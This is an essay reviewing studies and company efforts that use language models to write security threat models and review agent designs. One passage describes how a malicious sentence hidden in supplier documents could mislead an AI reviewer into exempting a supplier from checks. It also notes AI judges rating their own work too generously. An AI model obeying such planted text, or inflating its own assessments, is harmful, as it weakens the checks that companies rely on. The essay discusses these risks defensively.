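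Developers may ignore a correct finding if they can't tell what to do about it. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) interviewed 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about what makes a tool's threat report "actionable". *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a set of workshop slides by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, suggests that a useful finding identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. For example, "The purchasing agent can edit bank details, so a false invoice could redirect an £18,000 payment; remove that permission" does all three, while "An attacker could tamper with data" does none.

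### How well language models write threat models

The best published score comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). The study tested two tools on two practice applications deliberately built with 70 known vulnerabilities. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's conventional Threat Modeling Tool. An expert then checked which vulnerabilities each tool's threats covered.

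ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 (93%), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). In one application, an imitation bank with ten vulnerabilities in its AI customer support, ThreMoLIA found all ten and Microsoft's tool found none.

The 93% figure is for the best configuration. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 vulnerabilities with only a data-flow diagram, and 58 after the researchers supplied more documents and merged the results of two configurations. The practice applications are also public, so GPT-5's training data may have included them. The researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk.

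A larger problem is that the score measures only recall. Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, because a threat can be worth considering at the design stage even if the finished application lacks the matching flaw. That is reasonable, but a tool could then score well just by listing every threat it knows. If 65 findings are right, a list of 100 has a precision of 65% and a list of 1,000 has 6.5%, with the same recall. An architect reading the longer list would have to go through 935 wrong entries.

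A comparison with threat lists written by people is less favourable to AI. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists written by novices and experts for systems that use biometric authentication, such as fingerprint checks. The tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. Software matched the tools' threats to the human lists by similarity of meaning, so it may have missed some correct answers that were worded differently.

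Threat lists written by people are also an imperfect reference, because a tool that finds a real threat the experts overlooked appears to be wrong. People can overlook many threats, as the students in Scandariato's study did.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on the simpler task of sorting threats into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not always, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Models specially trained in telecommunications or security had no consistent advantage. Many of the models in these studies are now old, so current ones may do better.

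*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services that uses AI to read an application's source code and write threats, attack trees and remedies. For a chatbot, it warned that a dishonest employee could read stored conversations containing personal data, and recommended limiting each program's access to particular database tables. Three AI raters scored the results for seven sample applications, and another AI checker could only lower their scores.

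The threats, trees and remedies scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system did much worse at matching attack steps to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, where the raters accepted only 29% of the matches. The component that compared texts by similarity was at fault. When the same language model did the whole job in a single request, the raters accepted 63% of the matches.

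The evaluation had no list of real flaws for comparison, so these scores don't measure how many threats ThreatForest missed. The tool also produced an average of 241 remedies per application. At five minutes each, an architect would need about 20 hours to read them, which removes much of the benefit of writing them quickly.

| Source | What counted as the right answer | Would the test reveal missed threats? | Would it reveal false ones? |
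|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues (people) | STRIDE's catalogue, applied by two experts | Yes, if they are in the catalogue | Yes |
| Adamov and colleagues | Known vulnerabilities | Yes | No |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Lists by novices and experts | Only those that people had found | Not reliably |
| Leo and colleagues | AI raters' opinions | Only if the raters notice | Only if the raters notice |

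These results can't be ranked against one another because they use such different references. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), an earlier paper on the same tool, points out that researchers have no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model.

AI does better when a conventional program handles the parts that need no judgement. *ACaM* (2026) describes a system that works out what an AI agent can do. It combines a language model with *static analysis*, in which a program examines code without running it. On ten ordinary agents, the language model alone had an average F1 score of 0.81, static analysis alone 0.94, and the two together 0.97. The biggest gain came on an agent that static analysis handled badly, where the score rose from 0.66 to 0.89.

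This result is useful to an architect because an agent's access is usually the most important part of its threat model. The test covers only what an agent can do, which is easier to determine than whether the company should allow it.

### What companies have automated

*Big Cybersecurity Bet #4* (2026) describes an AI agent built by Box, a company that stores and manages business files online, to review its system designs. STRIDE reviews by Box's architects used to take weeks, and some approvals arrived after the code was already in use. The agent reads design documents and produces a summary, a map of trust boundaries and data flows, the most serious threats, and specific fixes. Box says analysis that once took days now takes minutes.

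Both people and other software use the agent's output. A coding agent can receive security requirements before it writes a program, and a review agent can later check the code against the threats identified during design. Other agents can use the same threats to plan attack tests and set up monitoring. The analysis changes when the design does. If this works, it closes a common gap between what reviewers recommend and what developers build.

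This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for accuracy, missed threats or the number of flaws that developers fixed. A review that takes minutes is an improvement only if it finds roughly what the slower one found. Errors also spread further in such a system, because the coding, review and testing agents may all work from a threat model that omits a trust boundary.

Box also acknowledges that most language models can list textbook threats but lack information about which internal boundaries the company relies on, how sensitive its different kinds of data are, and which designs it already considers safe. Without this information, the agent produces generic findings, which engineers learn to ignore. A general-purpose reviewer would certainly mention prompt injection for the agent that changes customers' addresses. But it would probably miss that the refund system posts cheques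 to the address on file, unless someone had written that down where the reviewer could read it.

Box is therefore trying to record this knowledge in a form its agents can use. Doing so seems worthwhile even if the AI reviewer turns out to be mediocre, since new employees need the same information.

Other large companies are working on similar systems. ThreatForest can pause at three points so an expert can correct its description of the application or its list of threats, and its makers say people must review the results before using them in a live system. Ericsson is working with Adamov and colleagues to assess ThreMoLIA for telecommunications networks, but the published results cover only the two practice applications.

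### When the reviewer and the agent share a model

A company may well use the same language model to write an agent's code, run the agent and review its design. The review may then miss flaws that the model also failed to detect while writing the code.

Suppose a system has 50 severe flaws and each reviewer misses 20% of them. If two reviewers make independent mistakes, both will miss only 4%, or 2 flaws. If they always miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10 flaws remain. Two copies of one model will fall somewhere in between, and the only way to find out where is to test them on known flaws. Because they may make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. This also applies to ThreatForest's AI raters, which agreed with one another quite closely.

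An AI model may also rate its own work too generously, which *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026) calls "self-preference bias". The paper uses AI agents to carry out established methods of evaluating software architecture, and it compared the AI judge's scores with people's to guard against this bias.

An attacker can exploit a weakness that an AI reviewer shares with the agent it reviews. Box's reviewer scans whole folders of design material, which could include documents from suppliers. A malicious sentence in one of them might cause the reviewer to conclude that an approved supplier needs no further checks. If the purchasing agent runs on the same model, wording that misleads the reviewer is also likely to mislead the agent after launch. The reviewer therefore needs its own threat model and should not have the power to approve anything.

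Using a model from another developer should help, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same flaws. A program that lists the agent's permissions without using a language model is a more independent check. A person who knows the business may also notice the refund cheques even if every model misses them.

### How much of the architect's job will remain?

In a personal blog post, *Phasing Out* (2024), Groenhout predicts that AI will replace security architects in three phases. AI would first speed up their work, then take over major tasks while people supervise, and finally do all of it. Security teams would become very small, and their remaining work would pass to AI agents, technologists and business leaders.

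There is a good case for at least the second phase. Architects spend much of their week reading documents, drawing diagrams, listing threats and checking designs against company rules, and language models can already make a first attempt at all of these. Leo and colleagues cite industry surveys which find that organisations either skip threat modelling or do it only for their most critical systems. For a system that would otherwise get no review, a mediocre AI review is a clear improvement. The human baseline is also lower than many architects would like to think, judging by Scandariato's students.

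Box instead expects its architects to spend less time on routine reviews and more on unusual problems, such as how to separate customers' data in a complex system or what might happen when several agents interact. Box says that agents aren't solving these problems today. Its argument depends on that limitation, which may not last because models are improving quickly.

There is a case for leaving decisions about acceptable risk to people even if a model can calculate the possible loss better than any employee. Whether the staff time saved by a purchasing agent is worth a possible loss of £10,000 a day depends on what the company values and can afford. The company, not the model, would lose the money and have to answer to customers and regulators. If the decision goes badly, the owners and the public need to be able to hold a person responsible.

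This argument is a stronger reason to keep the accountable executive's role than the architect's. The executive could read an AI's analysis and sign off without an architect. Both sides could therefore be right, because people could continue to accept the risks while companies employ far fewer architects.

However, an executive who can't judge the analysis is making the decision in name only. Someone has to notice that the threat model left out the refund system, or that its worst-loss figure assumes a cap nobody has tested. Groenhout himself warns that people may lose these skills as AI takes over the work that develops them. If junior architects never build a threat model themselves, a company may eventually have nobody who can tell a good one from a bad one. The company could reduce this risk by having people review a few designs each month without AI, then comparing their findings with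 the AI's.

For now, it makes sense for AI to draft every threat model and for an architect to correct the draft wherever an agent can cause serious harm. The architect should write down their main concerns before reading the draft, because a polished list can make it harder to think of what is missing.

### What a convincing trial would measure

Ideally, a trial of AI reviewers would count the serious incidents they prevent, but such incidents are too rare. Suppose 2% of agents cause a serious incident each year and better reviews would reduce this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few companies have that many high-risk agents.

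A smaller trial could measure how many serious flaws remain after review. Researchers would collect real agent designs and add some flaws, including ones that only someone who knew the business would recognise. They would randomly assign each design to an architect, an AI reviewer, or an architect working with AI. The designs and flaws would have to be new, so that no model could have seen them in training.

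*Beyond Automation* (2026), which studies how language models affect people who attack systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, provides a study design for part of this. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly split each pair between two conditions. Everyone had eight hours in the same test environment, and the researchers scored the severity of their findings on a standard scale.

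A trial of design reviews should record:

- the share of severe flaws that each review found, weighted by the loss each could cause;
- the number of false findings, and how long people took to dismiss them;
- the total hours spent, including the time to correct the AI's draft;
- how many flaws the developers fixed, and whether the fixes worked;
- what a separate red team could still do to the finished agents.

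Scorers should not know which reviewer wrote each report, because they may favour their colleagues' work or a tool they helped to build. Some design documents should contain hostile instructions aimed at the AI reviewer. The trial should also include several sound designs, because a reviewer that always reports a flaw will look impressive if every design has one.
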